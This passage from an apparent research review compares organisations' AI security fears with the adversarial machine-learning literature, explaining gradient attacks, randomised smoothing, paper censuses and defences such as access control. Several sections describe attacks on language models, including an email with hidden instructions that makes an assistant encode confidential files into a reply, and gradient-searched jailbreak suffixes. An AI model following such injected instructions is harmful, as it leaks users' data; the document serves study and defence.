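The strength of the evidence on misuse of outputs depends on whose model produces the output. In the World Economic Forum survey, 29% of respondents chose attackers' growing capabilities, with phishing, malware and deepfakes as examples. If a criminal uses a language model to write a convincing invoice and a payments company pays it, the criminal has misused a model's output, but the model isn't the company's, and the attack would work just as well on a company that used no AI. Misuse of outputs came a close second in the survey if the term includes such attacks, but the survey had no option specifically for misuse of the outputs of an organisation's own systems.

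The interviews with security staff were about the models their own teams used or might use. Over-reliance, a form of misuse that involves no attacker, received the highest rating. Participants considered the worst result to be a false negative, meaning a real attack that the model classified as harmless. Earlier studies of operations centres had found that staff were mainly troubled by false positives, harmless events that set off alarms, but a majority of these participants preferred language models to raise false alarms rather than miss attacks.

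Participants blamed over-reliance mostly on people. Inexperienced analysts tend to trust a suggestion more readily than senior colleagues do, and tired or busy ones accept it to save time. One manager described how someone skips a review because the model has been working fine, then skips it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check the output. The participants use language models to investigate attacks, so people who run a shopping assistant may worry about quite different mistakes.

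OWASP splits misuse of outputs into several entries. Between the two editions, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third and misinformation from ninth to seventh, while improper output handling fell from fifth to last. As with poisoning and backdoors in the 2020 interviews, a fear's rank depends partly on how finely the list divides it. If OWASP had combined these three entries, the result might have ranked higher than any of them did separately, but the published order isn't enough to tell.

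Excessive agency is the entry most relevant to agents, which are systems that use a language model to choose and carry out actions. The payments company's refund button, for example, lets a wrong or manipulated output move money. Bargury says expert judgement and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency, though his company sells protection against it. Misinformation ranks seventh, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that it is among the most common threats in the incident data. The experts may have ranked it there because they thought false answers usually do less damage, or are more a fault than a security problem.

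OWASP also publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, but it is another expert ranking, and the Forum asked about generative AI in general. Neither source measures how many organisations fear what their agents might do.

Lakera described developers as focused on misuse in its 2025 survey, which agrees with the interviews, but Lakera is a vendor. The evidence of concern about people trusting outputs too much therefore comes mainly from 25 interviews, while OWASP's experts are the main source for concern about models with too much power to act.

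### Insider access

Survey evidence about fears for AI systems is weakest on insiders. The World Economic Forum asked about insider threats only as a general cyber risk. Thirty-two percent of respondents said this risk had increased over the past year, and 61% said it had stayed the same. The question measured change, so respondents who saw no increase may still have considered the risk large. But when chief executives ranked seven cyber risks by concern, insider threat came sixth, both among those who considered their organisations highly resilient to attacks and among those who considered them insufficiently resilient. These groups were tiny, with about 27 and 16 people respectively, judging by the percentages the Forum gives for them elsewhere.

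In the same survey, 40% of organisations said they used AI tools to analyse users' behaviour and detect insider threats. They may have bought those tools mainly to protect payroll data or customer records rather than their AI systems.

Insiders appear in the interviews by Thurner and colleagues mostly as careless employees. The employees who sent work data to their private email accounts wanted to use ChatGPT, and nothing suggests they meant harm. This is closer to data leakage than to abuse of access. The Copilot that revealed everyone's salaries is a better example of the danger from malicious insiders, because a dishonest employee could have found the same information just by asking. However, a red-teamer discovered that permissions problem, and the interviewers didn't ask participants to rate malicious insiders.

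OWASP's list for language-model applications has no entry for insiders either. Its entries describe weaknesses in an application, several of which a malicious employee could exploit. In the 2022 survey, some free answers mentioned access control, which can restrict outsiders as well as staff. Lakera's finding that security analysts focus on unauthorised access has the same ambiguity and comes from a vendor. These surveys therefore do not show that practitioners rank insider access among their greatest fears about AI.

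Agents make it harder to survey organisations about what they fear, because one fear can fit several categories. The World Economic Forum warns that agents can build up excessive privileges, and that organisations will have to manage agents' credentials and permissions as carefully as those of human users. An outsider who hijacks an agent through a prompt injection gets whatever access the agent has, which may be as much as an employee's. A security lead could reasonably call this fear prompt injection, excessive agency or insider access, but a survey that allows one answer would record only one of them.

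## What do published attack papers study?

Attack researchers have spent much of their effort studying how small a change to an input will fool a trained model. This is a narrower problem than the ones these organisations describe. Since 2023 many researchers have turned to language models, but no reliable count shows how far the field as a whole has moved.

### How a gradient attack works

A model's loss measures how wrong its answers are. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues write the loss as L(θ, x, y), where θ is the model's parameters, x is the input and y is the correct answer. Engineers train the model by adjusting θ to reduce the loss on a fixed set of examples. An attacker instead changes x to increase the loss, leaving θ as it is.

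The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one number for each input value. Its sign shows whether raising that value would increase or reduce the loss, and its size shows how fast the loss would change. An attacker who has the parameters can compute all these numbers at once, even for an image with 150,000 values.

The attacker also needs a limit, or the attack could simply replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A common rule is that no value may move by more than a small amount, ε, from where it started. The attack then goes as follows:

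1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the allowed range around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount, α, upwards if its gradient is positive and downwards if it is negative.
4. If a value has ended up more than ε from its original, move it back to the edge of the range. This is the projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the loss no longer rises.

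This method is projected gradient descent, and the formula for one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))],

where xₜ is the input after t rounds, ∇ₓL is the gradient, and Π is the projection. With ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02, a value that moved the same way three times would be 0.06 from its original, so the projection would bring it back to 0.05. ("Descent" is an odd name for an attack that climbs. It comes from treating the attack as a descent on the negative of the loss.)

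A linear model shows why tiny changes can be enough. Suppose the payments company's fraud classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the transaction if the total is above zero. The gradient of this score is the list of weights. Suppose the weights, ignoring their signs, sum to 10, and a thief can move each value by 0.05. The thief lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one. Each move reduces the score by 0.05 times the size of the weight, so together they reduce it by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. A transaction that scored 0.4 now scores −0.1 and goes through.

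If those weights belong to 1,000 inputs and each has a size of 0.01, no single change moves the score by more than 0.0005. The attack works because all the changes move the score in the same direction. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.016. Images have far more than 1,000 values, so an attacker can combine many more small changes.

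One step is enough against a linear model, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the attacker takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Even then, the attack can get stuck at a point where the model's loss is higher than at nearby points but not the highest in the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

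They also used the attack as a defence, by training models on the altered images it produced. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best model for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly, but their model for small colour photographs classified only 46% correctly. Projected gradient descent is still used, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

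### Proofs about small changes

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. When an attack finds no adversarial example, a different attack may still find one. A certified defence avoids this problem by proving that none exists within a stated distance of the input.

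Randomised smoothing provides such a proof for almost any classifier. To classify an image, a program makes many copies of it and adds noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. It then runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. The proof applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original classifier.

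Let pA be the probability that the original classifier puts a noisy copy in the most common class, and pB the probability for the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change to the input that is shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

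The proof works because changing the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. In the worst case, the boundary between two classes is flat and at right angles to the shift, and the probability of the top class falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where d is the length of the change and Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. In the example, a change of length 0.3 could reduce the top class from 90% of the votes to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 could reduce it to 50%, a tie. The argument doesn't depend on how the original classifier works, so it applies to networks of any size.

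Nobody can calculate pA and pB exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates them from a sample of noisy copies and uses cautious bounds. The certificate therefore holds with a high probability that the user chooses, and each decision takes many runs of the model instead of one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes smoothing as the strongest certification method but names slow prediction and certification as its main weakness. The delay would matter to a payments company that has to approve a card while the customer waits.

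A radius of 0.64 is also very small for a photograph. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which range from 0 to 1 here. A change of length 0.64, spread evenly over all of them, moves each value by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017, which is 0.42 of one level on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. If the attacker puts the whole change into a single value, that value can move by about 163 levels.

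Accuracy falls as the radius grows. Cohen and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs on which random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. The smoothed classifier was right, and provably stayed right, on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3. Its accuracy with no attacker also fell, from 67% to 44%, because a larger radius requires more noise, which hides what is in the picture.

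The certificate covers every possible change within its radius, including changes by an attacker who knows all the parameters and changes found by methods not yet invented. Few defences in computer security offer a guarantee as strong. The certificate guarantees nothing outside the radius. Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote probabilities would give a different answer, so the guarantee can't be extended without more information about the classifier.

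A criminal might build a fake bank page and crop the bank's logo so that an image classifier won't recognise it. If the crop changes only 1,000 values, each by half the brightness range, the change has a length of √(1,000 × 0.5²), or 15.8, which is about 25 times the certified radius. Customers would still recognise the logo. The formula is even less suited to reworded messages, because it doesn't define a distance between "your invoice is overdue" and "we have not had your payment". Someone would have to define one and then prove a new theorem about it. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would protect against other sets of changes, but the defender would still have to choose the set in advance.

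The certificate also guarantees only that the classifier's answer won't change. If the classifier has mistaken a fake page for a real one, the certificate may guarantee the same mistake on every page close to it. The proof takes the trained model as given, so it doesn't protect against poisoning or against an employee who copies the model file.

### Three years of security conferences

Apruzzese and colleagues looked at the 1,549 papers published from 2019 to 2021 at the four leading security conferences: the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, the USENIX Security Symposium, the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They picked 131 as possibly relevant and then dropped 43, including those on federated learning, in which many parties train a model together. The remaining 88 papers, under 6% of the total, dealt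 with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. So even at the height of interest in adversarial examples, such work was a small part of academic security research.

Two of the researchers read each paper independently and then compared notes. Their paper-by-paper table assigns each paper one main kind of attack, with backdoors under poisoning. Adding up its rows gives these counts:

| Main attack | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
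|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 |
| Poisoning | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Model stealing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| All | 23 | 24 | 41 | 88 |

Evasion makes up just over half of the attack papers, but its share fell from 57% in 2019 to 49% in 2021, while poisoning grew from 17% to 27%. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that researchers were responding to the 2020 interviews in which organisations picked poisoning as the most harmful attack. That is possible, but there were only eight more poisoning papers in 2021 than in 2020, and the proceedings don't show why anyone wrote them. Model stealing was the least studied attack, although it ranked second in the interviews.

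The census is weaker evidence about gradients, because it sorted papers by the kind of attack, not by whether they used a gradient. Some evasion papers clearly didn't depend on one. In one, researchers projected flat "phantom" figures of people, and real self-driving cars stopped for them. Another paper describes an attack on the software that prepares an image before it reaches the model. The software turned the attacker's picture into a different one, which the model then labelled correctly.

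About three-quarters of the papers focused on attacks rather than defences (the source gives 72% in one place and 75% in another). Seventy-eight of the 88 papers considered only deep learning (neural networks). The other ten included older kinds of model, and two of those ten studied only older models. Some of the published attacks and defences may not work on a company's fraud classifier if it is a set of decision trees, because decision trees have no gradient to follow.

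Most of the papers (63%) used images as test data, though the share fell from more than 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021 as work on audio, graphs and games appeared. Apruzzese and colleagues report that 5% tested malware, phishing or intrusion detection. This figure looks too low, because their table lists five papers on malware and two on phishing, which already make up 8%. The table marks only two papers as using financial data. More than 80% of the papers attacked models that the researchers built themselves, and nearly 80% attacked a model on its own, without the software that would surround it in a product.

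A company deciding whether to worry about an attack would want to know what it costs the attacker. In 2020 and 2021, more than 60% of papers measured cost in some form, but often as the number of queries or the accuracy that a defence gives up. The census highlights only three papers that gave an attacker's cost in money. One used projectors that started at a few hundred dollars, and the queries for the attacks in the other two would cost a few dollars at commercial prices. Across the whole census, 27% of papers didn't mention cost. The share of papers that released their code rose from a quarter in 2019 to about 65% in 2021, and was 51% over the three years.

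All these figures describe security conferences. Much of the mathematics appeared elsewhere, including the paper by Cohen and colleagues, which came out at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* gives some idea of what the census misses. It counts the attack and defence papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy:

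| Where the papers appeared | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attacks per defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |

More than twice as many of the cited papers came from AI venues as from security venues. Three of the main machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) each had slightly more defence papers than attack papers. Computer-vision conferences had far more attack papers, with 4.6 for every defence paper at the conference with the most papers in this count and 17 at another. These ratios depend on which reviews were counted. A review of certified robustness adds many defence papers, while one on black-box attacks cited 34 attack papers for every defence paper. Still, someone who knew only the four security conferences would underestimate how much work has gone into defences, including proofs.

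### The move to language models

There appears to be no repeat of the census for later years, so its figures don't cover the period after chatbots spread. The largest recent count, *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026), covers only language models. It examined 932 papers from January 2023 to the first half of 2026 and recorded the attacks each one mentioned. Most papers mentioned jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its safety training should prevent.

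| Category | What the attacker does | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Gets harmful output past the model's safety training | 712 |
| Prompt injection | Plants instructions in outside material, such as a web page or file | 192 |
| Information disclosure | Extracts private data, hidden instructions or details of the model | 55 |
| Service disruption | Slows the model down, runs up its costs or makes it useless | 49 |
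| Decoding manipulation | Interferes with the way the model generates text | 44 |

A paper can appear in several rows. It is probably counted even if it mentions an attack only for comparison, so 712 is not the number of papers that introduced a new jailbreak.

Gradients are still common in this literature. Of the 932 papers, 376 refer to greedy coordinate gradient, a 2023 attack that searches for a string of text to add to a forbidden request. It is closely related to projected gradient descent, but words can't be changed in small numerical steps, so the program uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for pieces of the string, tries them and keeps the best one. After many rounds, the string often looks like gibberish, but the model answers the request.

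The targets have changed more than the table suggests. Iyer and colleagues merged different names for the same attack (greedy coordinate gradient had 29) and ended up with 2,521 distinct attacks. The share meant to get past a model's safety training fell from 92% in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026, while the share meant to hijack a system or its tools rose from 5% to 16%. The groups differ in whether the attacker needs the model to say something or to do something. Getting the payments company's assistant to write a phishing email belongs in the first group, and getting it to issue a refund belongs in the second. The number of distinct attacks grew in both groups, so researchers haven't lost interest in jailbreaks.

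Standard tests follow a similar division. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, runs 18 attack methods that all try to produce harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, both from 2024, plant instructions in the material an agent reads and check whether it misuses its tools or gives away data. None of the six benchmarks Iyer and colleagues examined tests attacks that run up costs, although one published attack made models use up to 46 times as many tokens (the units of text providers usually charge for). Iyer and colleagues conclude that public benchmarks cover at most a quarter of the possible combinations of target and technique. But the covered combinations contain about 80% of the attack types in their classification, because some combinations contain many more types than others.

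This count has serious weaknesses as a measure of what the field studies. Iyer and colleagues work for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and took their papers from a database that has no published rules for what it includes. When they checked it against another survey's references, it contained only 8 of the 26 attack papers that belonged in it. The database holds three papers from the first half of 2023 and 305 from the first half of 2026, so the early shares may rest on few papers. A language model extracted the attacks, and in a spot check it found 76 of 85. The classification also leaves out poisoning and backdoors, because it covers only attacks on models already in use. The exact shares are therefore unreliable, but the trend towards agents is probably real, since the gap between 5% and 16% is large.

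The other recent counts measure different things. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review, lists 198 works that propose attacks on language-model systems or defences for them. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found 72 papers on language models and security at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. It covers the same four security conferences as the census, but its total includes papers that use language models for security work, such as finding bugs, so it can't be used to update the census.

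Some of the growth would have happened even if security researchers' priorities had stayed the same. Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLLMs* that language models' share of all papers on a large preprint server rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2025. As many more people worked on these models, more people were bound to write about attacks.

Researchers also still publish many papers on adversarial examples, the older line of work. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list of these papers that had reached 13,697 entries when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. A group at Waseda has continued the list, using a classifier trained on his selection to choose papers, and had added 2,806 by 1 September 2026, 226 of them from August. Some of these papers concern models that handle both images and text, so the list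 overlaps with the literature on language models.

There is therefore no sound figure for how the field divides its effort between adversarial examples, poisoning and attacks on language models. Counts within the language-model literature also need care. At least some research on the leaks that organisations fear most must be counted under prompt injection rather than among the 55 papers on information disclosure. Iyer and colleagues found no attack type in the papers they reviewed that extracts information through instructions hidden in outside material, and they call this a gap in the literature. Yet two of the benchmarks they examined, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, test that attack, and the email that extracted company data from Microsoft's Copilot worked the same way.

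## How much of the gap is a difference in categories?

Practitioners usually name a fear after the harm, while researchers name an attack after the technique, so the same event can appear as "data leakage" on one list and "prompt injection" on the other. This makes the lists look further apart than they are. Researchers also leave some events out by definition. Vassilev and colleagues limit adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of these systems. They leave attacks on the surrounding computers to conventional cybersecurity and exclude failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. Security teams talk about "confidentiality", while researchers in this field tend to say "privacy", which they use for the theft of a model's parameters as well as the exposure of personal records.

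### Four kinds of data leak

Some leaks start when an employee pastes confidential material into an outside chatbot. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) says that Samsung banned its staff from using generative AI tools in 2023 after some had uploaded source code to one. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least weekly. Of the 601 who used them at work, 29% said they entered no sensitive information and 22% said they always removed it. The other 49% said they removed it sometimes, rarely or never. Most of what they entered was probably not very sensitive, since more than 90% said they never shared passwords, passport numbers or bank details.

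Nobody attacks a model in this case, so attack papers contain little about it. The relevant field is data-loss prevention, which tries to stop confidential data from leaving an organisation. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes how one payments company does this. Where the data requires it, a gateway inside the company searches prompts for personal and payment data before they reach the vendor. It can block the prompt, mask the sensitive data, or replace it with realistic substitutes and restore the real values in the answer. If a check fails to finish, the gateway doesn't send the prompt. But the same number can be harmless in one sentence and sensitive in another, so the gateway makes leaks less likely but doesn't rule them out. It also can't check what an employee types into a personal phone.

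A different kind of leak occurs when an assistant retrieves a file that the user has no right to see, like the Copilot that revealed everyone's salaries. The user may have asked an ordinary question. This is a failure of access control, the part of computer security that decides who may read what. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025) argues that only fixed permission checks can prevent it reliably. Some researchers use AI to do the filtering instead. *ARBITER* (2025) reports 85% accuracy for such a filter on synthetic test data. A 15% error rate would make an ordinary file server unusable, and the paper acknowledges that the filter isn't ready for use.

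Injected text can also make an agent send data out, which is an attack on a model. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, Alice asks an assistant to draft a reply to Bob's email. Bob hid instructions in the email that make the assistant look up confidential files and encode their contents in an innocent-looking reply. Alice can read the draft, notice nothing and send it. Bhatt and colleagues propose that the assistant should retrieve only documents that both Alice and Bob may read. Bob might still change the wording of the reply, but the assistant would have no secrets to put in it. Access control can therefore prevent this leak even if prompt injection remains unsolved.

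That solution depends on knowing who will receive the output, which is harder to control when an agent can use many tools. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have permission to read a file and still pass it to the wrong tool. The conditions for such attacks already exist in ordinary offices. Grosse and Ebert found that 12 percent of the at-work users they surveyed had given a chatbot access to other programs and uploaded material to it that they hadn't written themselves. The survey doesn't show how many of those chatbots an attacker could have hijacked.

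Finally, a model can repeat its training data. Researchers have studied this by planting made-up records in the training data and trying to extract them from the finished model. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who already knows more can generally extract more. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) notes that a permission check on files stops a model from retrieving a document but not from repeating one it has memorised.

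The best-known mathematical defence is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much one record can affect the model. Adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where the trainer chooses ε. With ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.11. But Bhatt and colleagues point out that confidential business information is often spread over many related documents. If 100 documents reflect the same pay policy, the limit for all of them together is e^(100 × 0.1), or about 22,000, which gives the policy almost no protection. A much smaller ε would protect the policy but make the model less useful.

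They propose an access rule instead, under which people may use a fine-tuned model (one given extra training on the company's own data) only if they may read every document in that data. Suppose the invented payments company has 200 employees, 6,000 documents that all of them may read, and 3,000 more that only the 40 support staff may read. It could train a model for everyone on the 6,000 documents, or one for support staff on all 9,000. One of the paper's strategies is to choose the option with the most permitted pairs of person and document. That is the model for everyone, with 1.2 million pairs against 360,000, even though the company may have wanted a model because of the support files. An administrator can avoid this by naming the intended users. The researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a version of this method, so they have an interest in presenting the other defences as inadequate.

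Someone who answers "data leakage" in a survey could mean any of these four events. The World Economic Forum's survey option, the exposure of personal data through generative AI, covers all of them.

### Three kinds of misuse

Research on jailbreaks covers users who want harmful output. Vassilev and colleagues call the aim of these attacks "misuse enablement". This research addresses only part of what practitioners fear, because a criminal doesn't need a jailbreak to get a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice. It also covers behaviour that few companies would fear. About a quarter of the regular users in the UK survey had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, citing entertainment, curiosity about its limits and the search for information about equally often.

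Overreliance by staff has no counterpart in attack research, because a model can be wrong without being attacked. Conventional software security doesn't cover it well either. Singh and colleagues compared the ten entries in OWASP's 2025 list with a standard catalogue of software weaknesses and found an equivalent for every entry except misinformation. Excessive trust in machines is a subject for human-factors research, which studies how people work with equipment.

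When a program acts on a model's output without checking it, the remedy long predates language models. Singh and colleagues match this risk to two familiar programming faults, failing to neutralise special characters in output and loading untrusted data unsafely. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, a post from the security firm NCC Group, nccdavid (2024) gives the example of software that stores a model's answers in a comma-separated file. An attacker who gets the model to add a comma can corrupt whatever reads the file next. At the payments company, an extra comma might put an order number in the refund column. Researchers may study how the attacker got the comma into the answer, but the company can prevent the damage by checking the output. nccdavid recommends treating the model as a possible attacker and giving it access to nothing that an attacker shouldn't be able to reach.

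### What an insider changes

"Insider access" describes a person's position, while attack taxonomies mostly describe technique. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by whether they can, for example, alter training data, model parameters or source code, and an employee may be able to do all three. An engineer at the payments company could carry out a white-box evasion for a gang, and an analyst could poison the classifier by relabelling some frauds as honest purchases before the monthly retraining.

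*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, also says that legitimate access makes both poisoning and the theft of parameters easier. But most of the insider cases it includes are alleged thefts of code or trade secrets. The programme's detectors inspect a finished model for backdoors, so they could be useful whether an employee or an outsider planted one.

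Research on model stealing is much less relevant to theft by insiders. One of its defences, a limit on queries, does not stop an employee from downloading the model file. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for unusually large downloads from a company's model storage, followed by a similar burst of outgoing traffic. The same monitoring could protect a customer database.

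A separate field studies insiders of every kind. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes two decades of work on detecting insider threats with machine learning. Other researchers plant decoys that honest staff have no reason to open, and *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026) models how repeated visits to these decoys should increase suspicion. This field often counts negligence as an insider threat, so it would include an employee who pastes source code into a chatbot. Such an event can increase an organisation's fear of both leaks and insiders without adding to the count of attack papers.

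### The fears set against the research

In the table, a match means that adversarial machine learning researchers study essentially the event that practitioners fear. A partial match means that researchers study only some versions of the event, or only one step in it.

| Fear | What happens | Closest research on attacking models | Judgement | Other research on the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | Staff paste secrets into an outside chatbot | None | No match | Data-loss prevention |
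| Data leakage | An assistant retrieves files the user may not see | Extracting text supplied to a model | Partial match | Access control |
| Data leakage | Injected text makes an agent send data out | Prompt injection | Match | Access control, tracking where data flows |
| Data leakage | A model repeats its training data | Training-data extraction, membership inference | Match | Access control for trained models |
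| Misuse of outputs | A user seeks harmful output | Jailbreaks | Partial match | Fraud and phishing prevention |
| Misuse of outputs | Staff trust a wrong answer | None | No match | Human factors |
| Misuse of outputs | A program executes a model's output | Prompt injection, if an attacker caused the output | Partial match | Web security |
| Insider access | An employee copies the model file | Model stealing, but through queries | No match | Insider-threat detection |
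| Insider access | An employee tampers with training data or a model | Poisoning, backdoors | Match | Insider-threat detection |
| Insider access | An employee uses the parameters to plan an evasion | White-box evasion | Match | Insider-threat detection |
| Prompt injection | Injected text makes an agent take a wrong action | Prompt injection | Match | Limits on an agent's permissions |
| Poisoning | An outsider corrupts training data | Poisoning, backdoors | Match | Supply-chain security |
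| Model stealing | An outsider copies a model through queries | Model stealing | Match | Monitoring of unusual queries |
| Evasion | A changed input fools a classifier | Evasion, mostly through small numerical changes | Partial match | Fraud and malware detection |
| None | A change below a fixed size alters an answer | Certified robustness | No match | None |

As with the survey rankings, the number of matches depends on how finely the list divides each fear, so it doesn't measure the gap.

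Practitioners and attack researchers agree most clearly about prompt injection, but researchers disagree about what to study next. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) claims that research on agents hasn't addressed the authorisation questions that older security research did. That seems too strong, since *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, includes access control and privilege separation among the defences it reviews. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes a more specific difficulty. A program normally has a developer who can decide what it may access, whereas an agent may have only a user who types a request and knows nothing about security. Someone still has to write the agent's permissions, and neither attack researchers nor practitioners have a settled way of doing it.

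Certified robustness is the clearest case of research without a matching fear. Some practitioners fear evasion, but none of the surveys or lists mentions changes that stay below a mathematical limit. The idea has had some influence on language-model security. Vassilev and colleagues describe SmoothLLM, a defence inspired by randomised smoothing that runs several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the answers. It needs extra queries and may make the answers worse.

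### How much of the gap is left?

Other fields cover many of the gaps in the table, at least nominally. A count of adversarial machine-learning papers would miss most of those fields' work, so it can't show that researchers neglect data leakage or insiders.

But a field can exist without having solved its problem. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) argues that data-loss prevention in organisations has concentrated on stored data and code repositories rather than live prompts, though the payments company's gateway is an exception. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) finds plenty of evidence that staff use unapproved AI tools but little about how organisations manage this in practice. Despite insider-threat research, even leading AI developers admit that they can't yet defend against the most sophisticated insiders, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026).

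Classifying a fear under an older field can also make it look more manageable than it is. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* warns that people who do not distinguish machine-learning security from general IT security may overestimate established defences. A company would make that mistake if it relied on file permissions alone to protect files that its model had memorised.

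The remaining gap is therefore mostly a difference in how much effort each problem gets. Researchers have worked hard on small-change evasion and related proofs, which few practitioners ask for, while less is known about problems that fall between fields, such as what an agent should be allowed to do with data it may legitimately read. Nobody can measure this gap, because the surveys don't record which events people had in mind. It would be large if everyone who chose data leaks as their main fear in the World Economic Forum's survey was thinking of pasted secrets, which attack research hardly addresses, and much smaller if they were all thinking of hidden instructions in emails, which attack researchers already study.

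## Do deployed systems give attackers the access that papers assume?

Deployed systems usually don't give attackers the access that papers assume if the attack needs a model's parameters or training data. In a 2023 survey, few practitioners said outsiders could reach either, though about a third let outsiders send inputs to a model and see its answers. Most products built on language models came after the survey. Many of them read emails, web pages and documents, so an outsider who can't query the model may still be able to get text into its input.

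### What outsiders could reach in 2023

Grosse and colleagues recruited 271 practitioners between 21 April and 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, social media and online groups for people who work with AI. Participants were not paid. Only the last seven of the 43 questions dealt with security, which helped the researchers reach people with no special interest in the subject. Just over half of the respondents had models in production, and about a third worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Respondents with several projects had to choose one to describe. The researchers compared the answers with published reviews of research on six attacks: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and attribute inference (working out traits of the training data from a model's parameters).

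Of all respondents, 32.8% let third parties send inputs and see outputs but kept the training data and parameters closed. Another 25.1% gave third parties no access. The share who skipped at least one of the four questions behind these figures was also 25.1%. Among the 203 people who answered all four, the first two shares were about 44% and 33%.

Training data was closed to third parties in 71.6% of cases and open in 6.6%. Parameters were closed in 75.5% and open in 7.7%. But 49.1% of respondents showed outputs to third parties.

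The next table gives the share of respondents whose systems offered the access that each attack needs.

| Attack | What an outsider needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box evasion | The parameters and a way to send inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | A way to send inputs | 34.6% |
| Poisoning through direct access | The training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor through direct access | The training data and a way to send inputs | 4.7% |
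| Model stealing | A way to send inputs and see outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | A way to send inputs and see outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | The parameters | 4.8% |

Some of these shares differ slightly from the access figures, probably because the researchers excluded systems where an attack would gain nothing, such as a model that anyone could download. Each of the six kinds of attack was possible on at least one system. But the 4.1% for white-box evasion represents about eleven people, so the attack with the most developed mathematics was possible on very few of these systems.

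According to Grosse and colleagues, another 7.4% of respondents let outsiders send inputs without showing them the outputs. If so, at least 46.4% of respondents accepted inputs from outsiders, but the paper elsewhere gives that share as 39.5%. The numbers would fit if the labels were swapped and these respondents showed outputs without accepting inputs, as a website does when it publishes a traffic forecast. This matters because an attacker who can only see outputs has far fewer options than one who can send inputs without seeing the outputs.

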